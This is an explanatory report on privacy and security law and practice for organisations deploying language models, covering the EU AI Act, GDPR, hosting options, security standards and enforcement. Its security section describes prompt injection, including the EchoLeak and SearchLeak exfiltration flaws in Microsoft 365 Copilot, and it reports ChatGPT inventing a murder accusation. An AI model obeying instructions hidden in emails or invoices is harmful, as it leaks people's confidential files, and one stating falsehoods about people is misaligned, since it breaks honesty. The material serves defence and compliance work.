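Developers of high-risk systems will have to test and document them, and design them so that people can oversee them and, as the Act requires, stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must appoint overseers with suitable training and authority, monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months and tell people that the systems help to make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private users must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants may count as the developer of a high-risk system and take on the developer's duties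 too.

The Act also covers decisions that Article 22 does not. People significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it, even if a person made the final decision. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An employer could use this basis to process the ethnicity data it needs to check whether its model ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower.

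### False statements and what correction means

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and false statements by ChatGPT have led to complaints. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's supervisory authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The story included correct details about his home town and family, which made it more believable. noyb argues that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

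A general model is at least as hard to correct as a fine-tuned one, and the ICO accepts that it is still unclear how people can have their details removed from a trained model (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). An organisation has more control over the text in its own files. If a model summarises a benefit claimant's dismissal as a resignation, the agency can correct the summary and tell anyone who received it. It should also check the source documents, because if the error came from one of them, the model will repeat it. If an official has already refused the claim because of the summary, the agency also has to reopen the decision.

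Opinions and predictions are harder to correct than facts. If a model writes that an applicant "seems unmotivated", there is no correct value to replace the remark with, though she can ask the employer to add her own statement to the file. A prediction that she will probably leave within a year is not inaccurate just because she stays, but she can challenge the data behind it. The CJEU confirmed in the Dun & Bradstreet case that the right of access must enable people to check that their data are correct. An employer should therefore keep the exact input behind each ranking. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong date came from the CV or from the model.

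## Which technical designs keep sensitive data under control, and what does each give up?

An organisation can keep outside companies from reading its files by running an open-weight model on its own machines. As of December 2026, this requires expensive hardware, and the model will be at least three months behind the best hosted ones. A locally run assistant can still open the wrong file or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. To prevent the resulting leaks, the organisation has to control what the model can read and where it can send text.

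### How data leak from a deployed model

Suppose the insurer connects an assistant to its claims database, shared folders and mailboxes. The search software often has its own account, which can open everything. If the software does not check the permissions of the person asking, a trainee in marketing could ask which claimants suffer from depression and get a list.

Software that checks confidentiality labels can still fail. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes one such case. Customers had set a policy to keep Microsoft's Copilot Chat away from emails and files with certain labels, but a coding error let it use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were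 not already allowed to see, Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. The notice also appeared on an NHS support site, but the NHS said the fault had not exposed patient information, according to Ada Derana. The harm was probably small, but these customers had wanted to keep the labelled text out of the model altogether, and their policy failed to do so for at least two weeks.

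Logs can also expose sensitive data, because the assistant, the search index and the monitoring software may each keep a copy of the same prompt. If an outside support company can read one of these logs, the surgeon's report on the cyclist's wrist is less protected there than in the claims database.

Agents can leak more data because they can take actions. An agent that uses a claims handler's full login can open every claim the handler can, and may also be able to send email. A single mistake could then expose thousands of files.

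Prompt injection lets an outsider cause such a mistake on purpose. *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists documents, web pages, support tickets, logs and tool output among the places where an attacker can hide instructions. The attacker needs no password if the model reads text from outside, and an insurer receives emails and repair invoices from strangers every day. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence, so it may follow a sentence in an invoice as if it were the user's instruction.

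### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider could make Copilot send out data from a user's files without the user clicking anything, as SecurityWeek explains. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and, according to Windows Central, had fixed it on its own servers by May, so customers did not have to install anything. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, records no exploitation of it.

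Copilot's permission checks did not prevent this. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot follows strict permission rules, but the user was entitled to open both the stranger's email and the confidential files, so the rules blocked neither. The researchers argued that an email from an untrusted sender should never be able to reach privileged data.

Similar flaws have appeared since. In June 2026 the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) recorded one that combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws and let attackers steal emails and authentication codes. The security company Varonis found it and Microsoft patched it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another, which has also been fixed. Copilot's customers get these repairs automatically, while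 an organisation that builds its own assistant has to find and fix such flaws itself.

### Four places to run the model

| Where the model runs | Who could read the text while the model works on it | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's service with zero data retention | The supplier and whoever operates its servers | Features that store data, and some of the strongest models |
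| A private region of a public cloud | The cloud company | Some choice of models, and money for reserved capacity |
| Confidential computing | Only software inside the protected environment, unless someone breaks the hardware | A little speed, and any model whose developer does not offer it this way |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | The organisation's own administrators | Months of progress in capability, and money for hardware and staff |

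Zero data retention limits what the supplier keeps afterwards, but the supplier still has to decrypt the prompt to compute the answer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that prompts and answers normally sit unencrypted in the machine's memory, where the host's operating system or someone with physical access could read them.

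A hosted service lets the customer use leading models without buying hardware. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score, 58, on its index of office, coding and science tasks, at $10.04 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. An insurer may therefore save far more by testing several hosted models on its own letters than by changing where the model runs.

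In a private region, the cloud company runs the model in a location the customer chooses and connects it to the customer's private network. Depending on the service, the model's developer may never receive the prompts. The customer can apply the same access rules and encryption keys it uses for its other cloud data. But the cloud company still operates the machines, so the text is as readable in memory as it is at any other host. Customers who need guaranteed capacity usually reserve it by the hour and pay even when nobody is using the model. Private-region customers mostly get the same models as everyone else, although new ones can reach some regions late.

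### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the host from reading the customer's data. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the host's software never holds, and the graphics chips that run the model extend this protection to their own memory and connections. Before sending any data, the customer asks the hardware for a signed statement of which software it has loaded, a step called *attestation*. If the software differs from what the customer expects, the customer sends nothing.

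Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. If the approved software writes every prompt to an ordinary log, the host can read the log, so someone has to inspect the software before approving it.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran models on the same eight-chip server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, while standard software with poor settings lost 30–40%. Most of the difference comes from encrypting each command to the graphics chip, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a synthetic test, generating one token for a batch of requests took about 181 commands. With the protection on, this step took 2.4 times as long when the software sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it bundled them. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower with the protection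 on, which matters to an insurer that wants to fine-tune a model this way.

Results for an older chip, Nvidia's H100, vary. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% less text processed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found response times 21–30% longer. An insurer that drafts letters overnight would hardly notice either slowdown, but customers waiting for a chatbot's reply might notice the longer response times.

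Confidential-computing hardware can be broken. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets with a device fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, TEE.fail, also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips. Intel (2025) treats physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of its protection. Guarded data centres make these attacks difficult for intruders, but the people best placed to fit such a device work for the host, which confidential computing is supposed to exclude. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes an attack that uses only software to break attestation on AMD's first generation of confidential-computing processors, so customers should ask which generation of chip they are renting.

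Even so, the host needs a sophisticated attack to read a prompt that it could otherwise copy from memory. The hardware may also help with transfers abroad, because a host without the keys has no readable file to give a foreign court. No court has yet decided whether such hardware is enough.

### An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines

If the insurer downloads a model's weights and runs them in its own data centre, no supplier receives the claim files. Only the insurer's own administrators and anyone who breaks in can read them. But the insurer becomes responsible for updates, security and misuse monitoring, which a supplier would otherwise handle.

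The largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At four bits each, the parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has about 1,464 gigabytes of usable graphics memory, which leaves very little room for the documents the model has to read. The insurer would realistically need two such servers, and each costs several hundred thousand dollars. If only the claims department uses them, for 40 hours a week, they sit idle 76% of the time. A smaller model is much cheaper to run. Asad and Grunseid ran one with 229 billion parameters on four chips.

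Estimates of how much capability an organisation loses by using an open-weight model instead of a closed one depend on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December, a closed model had first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier. In a May analysis, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

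Open models tend to lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October to rely mostly on private material, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions that are on the web. Private tests are therefore probably the better guide to how a model will handle an insurer's claim files, which are not on the web either.

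For many office tasks, the lag of open-weight models hardly matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open-weight and hosted models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so that limit may be too high, but drafting a settlement letter from a one-page brief is well below it. If the model must work through a 400-page medical file without help, the insurer should compare an open-weight and a hosted model on old claims before buying any servers.

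### The objections to Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi.

In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) objected to American companies' growing use of Chinese models. They compared it to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment, after which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairs' examples include the coding tool Cursor, whose maker based its flagship model on one from Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026),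 this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The chairs also worry about how the models behave, citing research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but this is not yet law (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

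Data protection depends heavily on whether an organisation runs the weights itself or uses the developer's online service, which sends every prompt to the developer. If the developer's servers are in China, a European customer needs a legal ground for the transfer and cannot rely on an EU adequacy decision, because China has none. When a company runs the weights on its own servers, the developer receives nothing. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection, although the software around them can. The chairs themselves accept that user data are much less likely to reach China when a company hosts the models on American servers, IANS reports. Airbnb does this with customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.

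The chairs' other concerns still apply to local use. An insurer could block the server's outgoing connections, load the weights only from a file format that cannot contain executable code, and use a different model to write software. The insurer should also keep the model easy to replace. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it could abandon most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. A company that works for the US government may prefer to accept Ergo's longer lag now.

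### Permission checks and masking

The remaining controls work wherever the model runs. Permissions should be checked during search. The system records who may open each document when indexing it, then filters out search results the user may not open before any text enters the prompt. Telling the model to keep certain files secret is no substitute, because their text is already in the prompt.

Permissions stored in a search index go out of date. If a handler leaves the injury team on Monday and the index updates on Friday, she can search injury claims for four more days. Checking each document's permissions in the original system avoids this but slows every search. The insurer can also test its access controls by planting a decoy file with an invented phrase in a restricted folder and running an automated search for the phrase every day from an account without access. A similar test with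 a labelled draft email could have caught Copilot's fault on the day it appeared.

Masking replaces names and other identifiers with placeholders before the prompt leaves the organisation, then restores the originals in the answer. Like all redaction software, it misses some identifiers, and it can remove information the model needs. If the software blanks out every date, for example, the model cannot tell how long someone was off work. Shifting all the dates in a file by the same number of days instead preserves the intervals. The software must also use the same placeholder for a person throughout, or the model may treat one witness as two.

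### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent should have its own credentials, limited to the task at hand. The insurer could issue a credential that opens a single claim, allows reading but not editing, and expires after ten minutes. A hidden instruction in a repair invoice could then expose at most one claim. A separate program could send the finished letter, and only to the address already in the claims system.

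This kind of limit is more reliable than trusting the model to notice an attack. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested six models and concluded that protection came from restricting where the agent could send data or from isolating its capabilities. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 simulated attacks that hid instructions in material the agents met during long tasks. A substantial share of the attacks succeeded, the models rarely refused explicitly, and more capable models were not automatically safer. Giving the agent firmer instructions was the best single defence, but it affected how well some models did their ordinary work.

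However, published attack rates need careful reading. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs twice. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was targeting, but 1.2% when the scoring checked what the agent did with the tool. One model's reported rate of 62.8% fell to zero, because the model had read the hidden instruction in 41 of 43 attacks and ignored it every time. Another error kept 91% of the attacks from reaching the agent but still counted them as trials, which would make a weak defence look strong. A buyer should ask a vendor for the recorded runs behind its figures and test the agent on the buyer's own documents.

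Narrow access makes agents less useful. An agent that can open only one claim cannot detect that the same repair shop has sent identical invoices for six other claims. The insurer could run fraud checks as a separate task, with access to invoices but not to medical reports. Someone has to design these permissions for every task, and each step that needs a person's approval reduces the time the agent saves.

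### Output filters and logs

An output filter checks text before it leaves the system. Simple rules work well for things with a fixed form, such as bank account numbers or links to unknown websites. They work less well for information that can be phrased in many ways. A filter that blocks the word "depression", for example, will miss "has been seeing a psychiatrist since March". *INFUSE* also found that filters built to catch harmful conversations transferred poorly to injected instructions hidden in an agent's working material.

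False alarms also limit how useful a filter is. Suppose 10 of 10,000 letters contain someone else's medical details, and the filter catches 90% of these but also stops 2% of the harmless letters. Staff would have to read about 209 letters to find 9 leaks, and one leak would still get through. That workload is reasonable for injury claims, but reviewers who see more than 20 false alarms for every leak may start to approve letters without reading them.

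Logs let the insurer investigate a leak, but a log with full prompts also creates a second copy of the medical data in them. The insurer can instead record who asked, when, which model and instructions the system used, and which version of each document it retrieved. An investigator with the right permissions can then rebuild the prompt from the original files. Once the insurer deletes a file, the log no longer reveals its contents, but nobody can rebuild the prompts that used it. For decisions that people may challenge, the insurer should therefore keep the exact input and output with the claim file, under the same access rules and deletion date, and leave them out of the general log.

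## Which security standards apply, and what does a certificate prove?

The GDPR does not require any particular security standard, and no certificate proves that an organisation complies with it. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working routine for managing risks, and an audit report shows that a supplier's controls worked in the cases the auditor checked. An insurer that has both documents can still send one claimant a letter containing another claimant's diagnosis.

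### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, weighing the state of the art and the cost against the likelihood and severity of harm to people. It gives four examples: pseudonymising and encrypting data, keeping systems secure and available, restoring access quickly after an incident, and regularly testing whether the measures work. It names no product or standard. IAPP's *Implementing appropriate security under the GDPR* treats "appropriate" as central to the duty. An assistant that reads injury claims needs stronger protection than one that reads press releases, and security that was adequate in 2018 may not be adequate today.

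In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was adequate. An insurer whose LLM assistant leaks a medical report will therefore want evidence that it chose its security measures sensibly before the leak. A recognised standard lists measures to take, and an auditor can confirm that the insurer took them.

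Standards also help the insurer to judge suppliers, because it cannot send its own inspectors to every data centre where a model might run.

### Certificates for management systems

The best-known security standard is ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and treat its security risks. An auditor reads the documents, then interviews staff and checks samples of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

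At the insurer, the auditor might ask for the risk assessment of the claims assistant, the list of people who can open injury files, and proof that former employees have lost their access. All of this could be in order even if the assistant mixes up two files and puts the wrong diagnosis in the cyclist's letter. The handler is entitled to open both files, so the mix-up breaks no access rule, and the auditor has no reason to read the letters.

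ISO/IEC 27701 applies the same method to privacy, for controllers and processors of any size. ISO and IEC published the second edition on 14 October 2025 (IEC, 2025). Organisations used to need 27001 as a foundation for 27701, but they can now adopt 27701 on its own (BSI Group, *ISO/IEC 27701:2025*). A buyer who sees only a 27701 certificate should therefore ask separately about security.

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers the management of AI. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under its clauses, an auditor would look for:

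- a written statement of which activities and AI systems the management system covers
- criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
- an assessment of how each system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society
- a list of the chosen controls, with reasons for including or excluding each one
- management's approval of the risks that remain
- internal audits, and records of what the organisation did about the faults they found

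The insurer makes most of the important choices itself. It draws the boundary of the system, sets the risk criteria and decides which of the standard's reference controls it needs. It could decide, for example, to accept a factual error in 2% of drafts because handlers check every draft. If it sends 20,000 letters a year and handlers catch 90% of the errors, 40 wrong letters still reach claimants. An auditor could still issue the certificate after finding that the insurer measured the error rate, compared it with its criteria and obtained management's approval.

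The standard does cover some failings. For example, an insurer that switched to a new model without reassessing the risks would breach its requirements, even if the new model turned out to be better.

Microsoft obtained a 42001 certificate for Copilot and Copilot Chat in 2025. In January 2026, a coding error came to light that had let Copilot Chat use confidential emails against customers' settings. The error did not make the certificate false, because the standard requires an organisation to manage its risks and correct its faults, and Microsoft corrected this one.

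The standard is now also a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) records its publication in Slovenia in May 2026. A European standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only once the Commission has listed it for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal, so European adoption alone does not make certificate holders compliant.

### Audit reports on a supplier's controls

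Customers of American suppliers usually receive a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines the supplier's security and, if the supplier chooses, its availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The report contains the auditor's opinion, the tests and any exceptions found, so it is more informative than a one-page certificate. It also lists what customers must do themselves, such as removing the accounts of their own former staff.

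Germany's counterpart is C5, a catalogue of criteria for cloud services from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Both schemes have two types of report. According to BDO's *BSI C5*, Type 1 assesses how the supplier designed its controls, and Type 2 assesses how well they worked over a period. A C5 Type 2 report has been required in German healthcare since July 2025, according to Rödl & Partner (2025).

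Even a Type 2 report relies on samples. If 200 people left the supplier during the year, the auditor might pick 25 at random and find that all of them lost their access on time. The auditor could then be 95% confident only that no more than about 20 of the 200 had kept their access too long.

The BSI published a new version, C5:2026, on 7 April. It has 168 criteria in 17 domains, including new ones on confidential computing and on separating different customers' data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that providers and their parent companies must also disclose which country's law they are subject to. This helps customers worried about the US CLOUD Act.

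The new C5 criteria are mandatory only for audits starting on or after 1 June 2027, although KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* notes that providers may adopt them earlier. Until then, a clinic that receives a C5 report should check which version it uses, because the previous one dates from 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

A clean report would give the clinic good reason to trust the provider's data centre. But the clinic's own search index could still show psychiatric notes to a physiotherapist, and the model could still leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* comes closer to addressing such problems because it adds criteria on robustness, data quality, explainability and bias to those in C5. However, it dates from 2021, so it also predates today's assistants.

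### Technical guidance for AI

OWASP (2026), an open community of security specialists, gives more specific advice on language models. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, updated in August, begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven as supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in search indexes, and improper handling of outputs.

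For this edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones become public. That is plausible, but a low count is also consistent with experts overestimating the threat. The second place of sensitive information disclosure is better supported, because the experts' view and the incident record agree closely. Misinformation ranks only seventh, although it is among the most frequent causes of incidents.

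OWASP recommends limiting what the model can do and where its output can go, as do Rahman and Kim, who tested attacks on agents. OWASP publishes its list as a guide to risks and does not certify anyone against it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a full European standard with 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body that grew out of telecommunications, would class the insurer as a "system operator", and also as a "developer" if it fine-tunes a model. The insurer would have to:

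- give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function
- test the system before deployment, and repeat evaluations of any released model it intends to use
- log what the system and its users do
- warn users before it updates the model
- securely delete the relevant data when it retires the system

The ETSI standard only recommends using independent security testers. ETSI has a companion document for assessing whether a system conforms, so a buyer could ask for an assessment. But the standard warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied the controls.

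In the United States, most of the guidance from the standards institute NIST is voluntary or unfinished. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is revising it. In July 2024, it added a profile for generative AI that lists risks and suggests actions. A second profile, on cybersecurity, is still a preliminary draft, on which NIST (2025) invited comments until 30 January 2026. NIST is still reviewing those comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI.

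NIST's planned control overlays would probably be more useful to an organisation that wants exact instructions. They would adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies already use, to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five use cases, including language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as credit scoring. The overlay for language model assistants is not finished, so no vendor can truthfully claim yet that its chatbot meets it.

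| Standard | Status in December 2026 | What a buyer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 edition | The certificate, its scope and the list of excluded controls |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Second edition, October 2025 | The same, plus evidence of security if the supplier has no 27001 certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 edition, now also a European standard | Confirmation that the scope includes the product on offer |
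| SOC 2 | In use | The Type 2 report, with exceptions and customer duties |
| C5 | 2026 version, mandatory for audits from June 2027 | The Type 2 report and the version it follows |
| OWASP Top 10 | 2026 edition | Results of tests for each of the ten risks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard since December 2025 | An assessment, and the name of whoever carried it out |
| NIST overlays | In development | Nothing final for language models |

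### GDPR certificates and codes of conduct

None of these certificates or reports is a certification under the GDPR, which has its own system. Under Articles 40 and 41, an industry association can draw up a code of conduct, a supervisory authority approves it, and an accredited body monitors the companies that sign up. Certificates under Article 42 last up to three years and cover particular processing operations, so the insurer could have its handling of injury claims certified, for example, but not the whole company.

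A national authority approves the criteria for a certificate, or the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) approves them for a European Data Protection Seal (EDPB, 2026). The board approved the first seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022. *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes two further decisions of 16 April 2026. One updated Europrivacy's criteria, and the other approved Europrivacy as a tool for transferring personal data abroad.

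These schemes play little part in the market for language models. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. The best-known code, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, covers cloud services in general, and its signatories still have to work out what protection their data needs. O'Reilly's *Security Requirements*, a chapter from a guide to the code, notes that the code's first security control requires measures that fit the sensitivity of the customer's data. This requirement largely repeats Article 32.

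Under Article 32, an organisation can use an approved certificate or code as one element in showing that its security is appropriate. Article 28 allows the same for showing that a processor's guarantees are sufficient. Authorities must also take an approved certificate or code into account when they decide on a fine. But a certificate does not reduce the organisation's responsibility or limit the authority's powers. An ISO certificate or SOC 2 report has no special status under these articles, though the insurer can submit one as ordinary evidence.

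### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

Supporters mainly argue that certificates save work. If 3,000 customers each spend 30 hours questioning the same supplier, the total is 90,000 hours. If one audit takes 2,000 hours and each customer needs five hours to read the report, the total falls to 17,000. AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* presents its C5 report as something customers and their advisers can use in their own assessments. The US government's FedRAMP programme and the assurance scheme proposed for British banks are based on the same idea.

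Critics reply that auditors mostly certify paperwork. The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and often decides which products the audit covers. Heise online adds that extensive audits are expensive and so favour established companies. A small European host may be as secure as a large American one but unable to afford the audit.

Data on breaches and insurance claims do not show how much a certificate itself helps. The British government reports that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme popular in American healthcare, reported that fewer than 1% of its certified systems suffered a breach in 2024. But both bodies promote the schemes they measure, and careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate.

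A certificate can attract untrustworthy applicants. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out.

The British figure is still encouraging because Cyber Essentials requires specific technical measures, such as prompt updates and secure settings. It suggests that the controls behind a certificate matter more than the management system around them. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a similar comparison, and breach statistics would not in any case count errors such as a letter that misstates the cyclist's prognosis. The insurer can use audit reports to rule out suppliers with poor basic security, and use the time saved to test the assistant on its own claim files.

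## How strictly are the rules enforced, and how much use escapes them?

European authorities have made language model suppliers change their products, but they have collected very little in fines. Fines on organisations whose staff put personal data into a model appear to be even rarer. Authorities mostly learn of such cases when an organisation reports itself, so they miss most use that nobody notices or reports.

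### What an authority can do

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a supervisory authority can demand information, issue a reprimand, order changes, or restrict or ban the processing. Article 83 adds fines in two tiers. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures in security, processor contracts or impact assessments. The limits rise to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, people's rights, or the rules on lawful basis or transfers abroad. People who suffer harm can also claim compensation in court.

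A company that operates across the EU normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. This arrangement, called the *one-stop shop*, determined the outcome of the most prominent case about a language model.

### Italy against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI cut off Italian users. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take a list of measures. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, all within weeks.

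The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes the fine as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a lawful basis, had informed people poorly and had no age check. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach and had not run an information campaign the regulator had ordered earlier.

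On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision, solely because the Garante lacked the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet reached a final decision.

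The Garante had argued that it could keep cases about breaches that had ended and pass on only those about continuing breaches. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It added that an authority would have to decide what sort of breach had occurred, which is part of the merits, before anyone knew whether it had the power to hear the case. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections, so the ruling does not settle whether the company trained ChatGPT lawfully.

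*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, argues that it may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch, because Ireland's power comes from the Dublin subsidiary, which did not exist then. The gap may be smaller than the critics fear, since the court relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB expects the lead authority to continue a transferred case. Still, a company under investigation can now open a European office shortly before a decision and send every pending case back to an earlier stage. The critics suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to resolve the question.

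The ruling weakens emergency orders less. It notes that Article 66 still lets any authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. These measures can last at most three months, but the 2023 ban on ChatGPT led to changes in the service within one month.

Other authorities have also got results without fines. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Irish authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause for almost a year its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Two months later it took X to court, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok. By March 2026, however, no authority except the Garante had issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Authorities can still fine suppliers, but the fines can be small. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI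 €158,000 in July 2026, partly for a late impact assessment.

### DeepSeek's online service

The rules are harder to enforce against a supplier with no European office. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) because people in Italy could use the service. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing their data, citing among other things a privacy policy available only in English and the storage of data in China.

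DeepSeek only partly obeyed. Longo found in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website still worked in Italy, and that the app still worked for anyone who had already downloaded it. Italian law lets the authorities make internet providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football, but Longo reports that it gave the Garante no such power over privacy breaches. The Garante wrote to an association of providers, which declined to block anything without a legal obligation.

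The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app in Germany, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the companies to review such a report but lets them decide whether to remove the app. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* found that the app was still available in August. Google had refused to remove it, and Apple had not replied.

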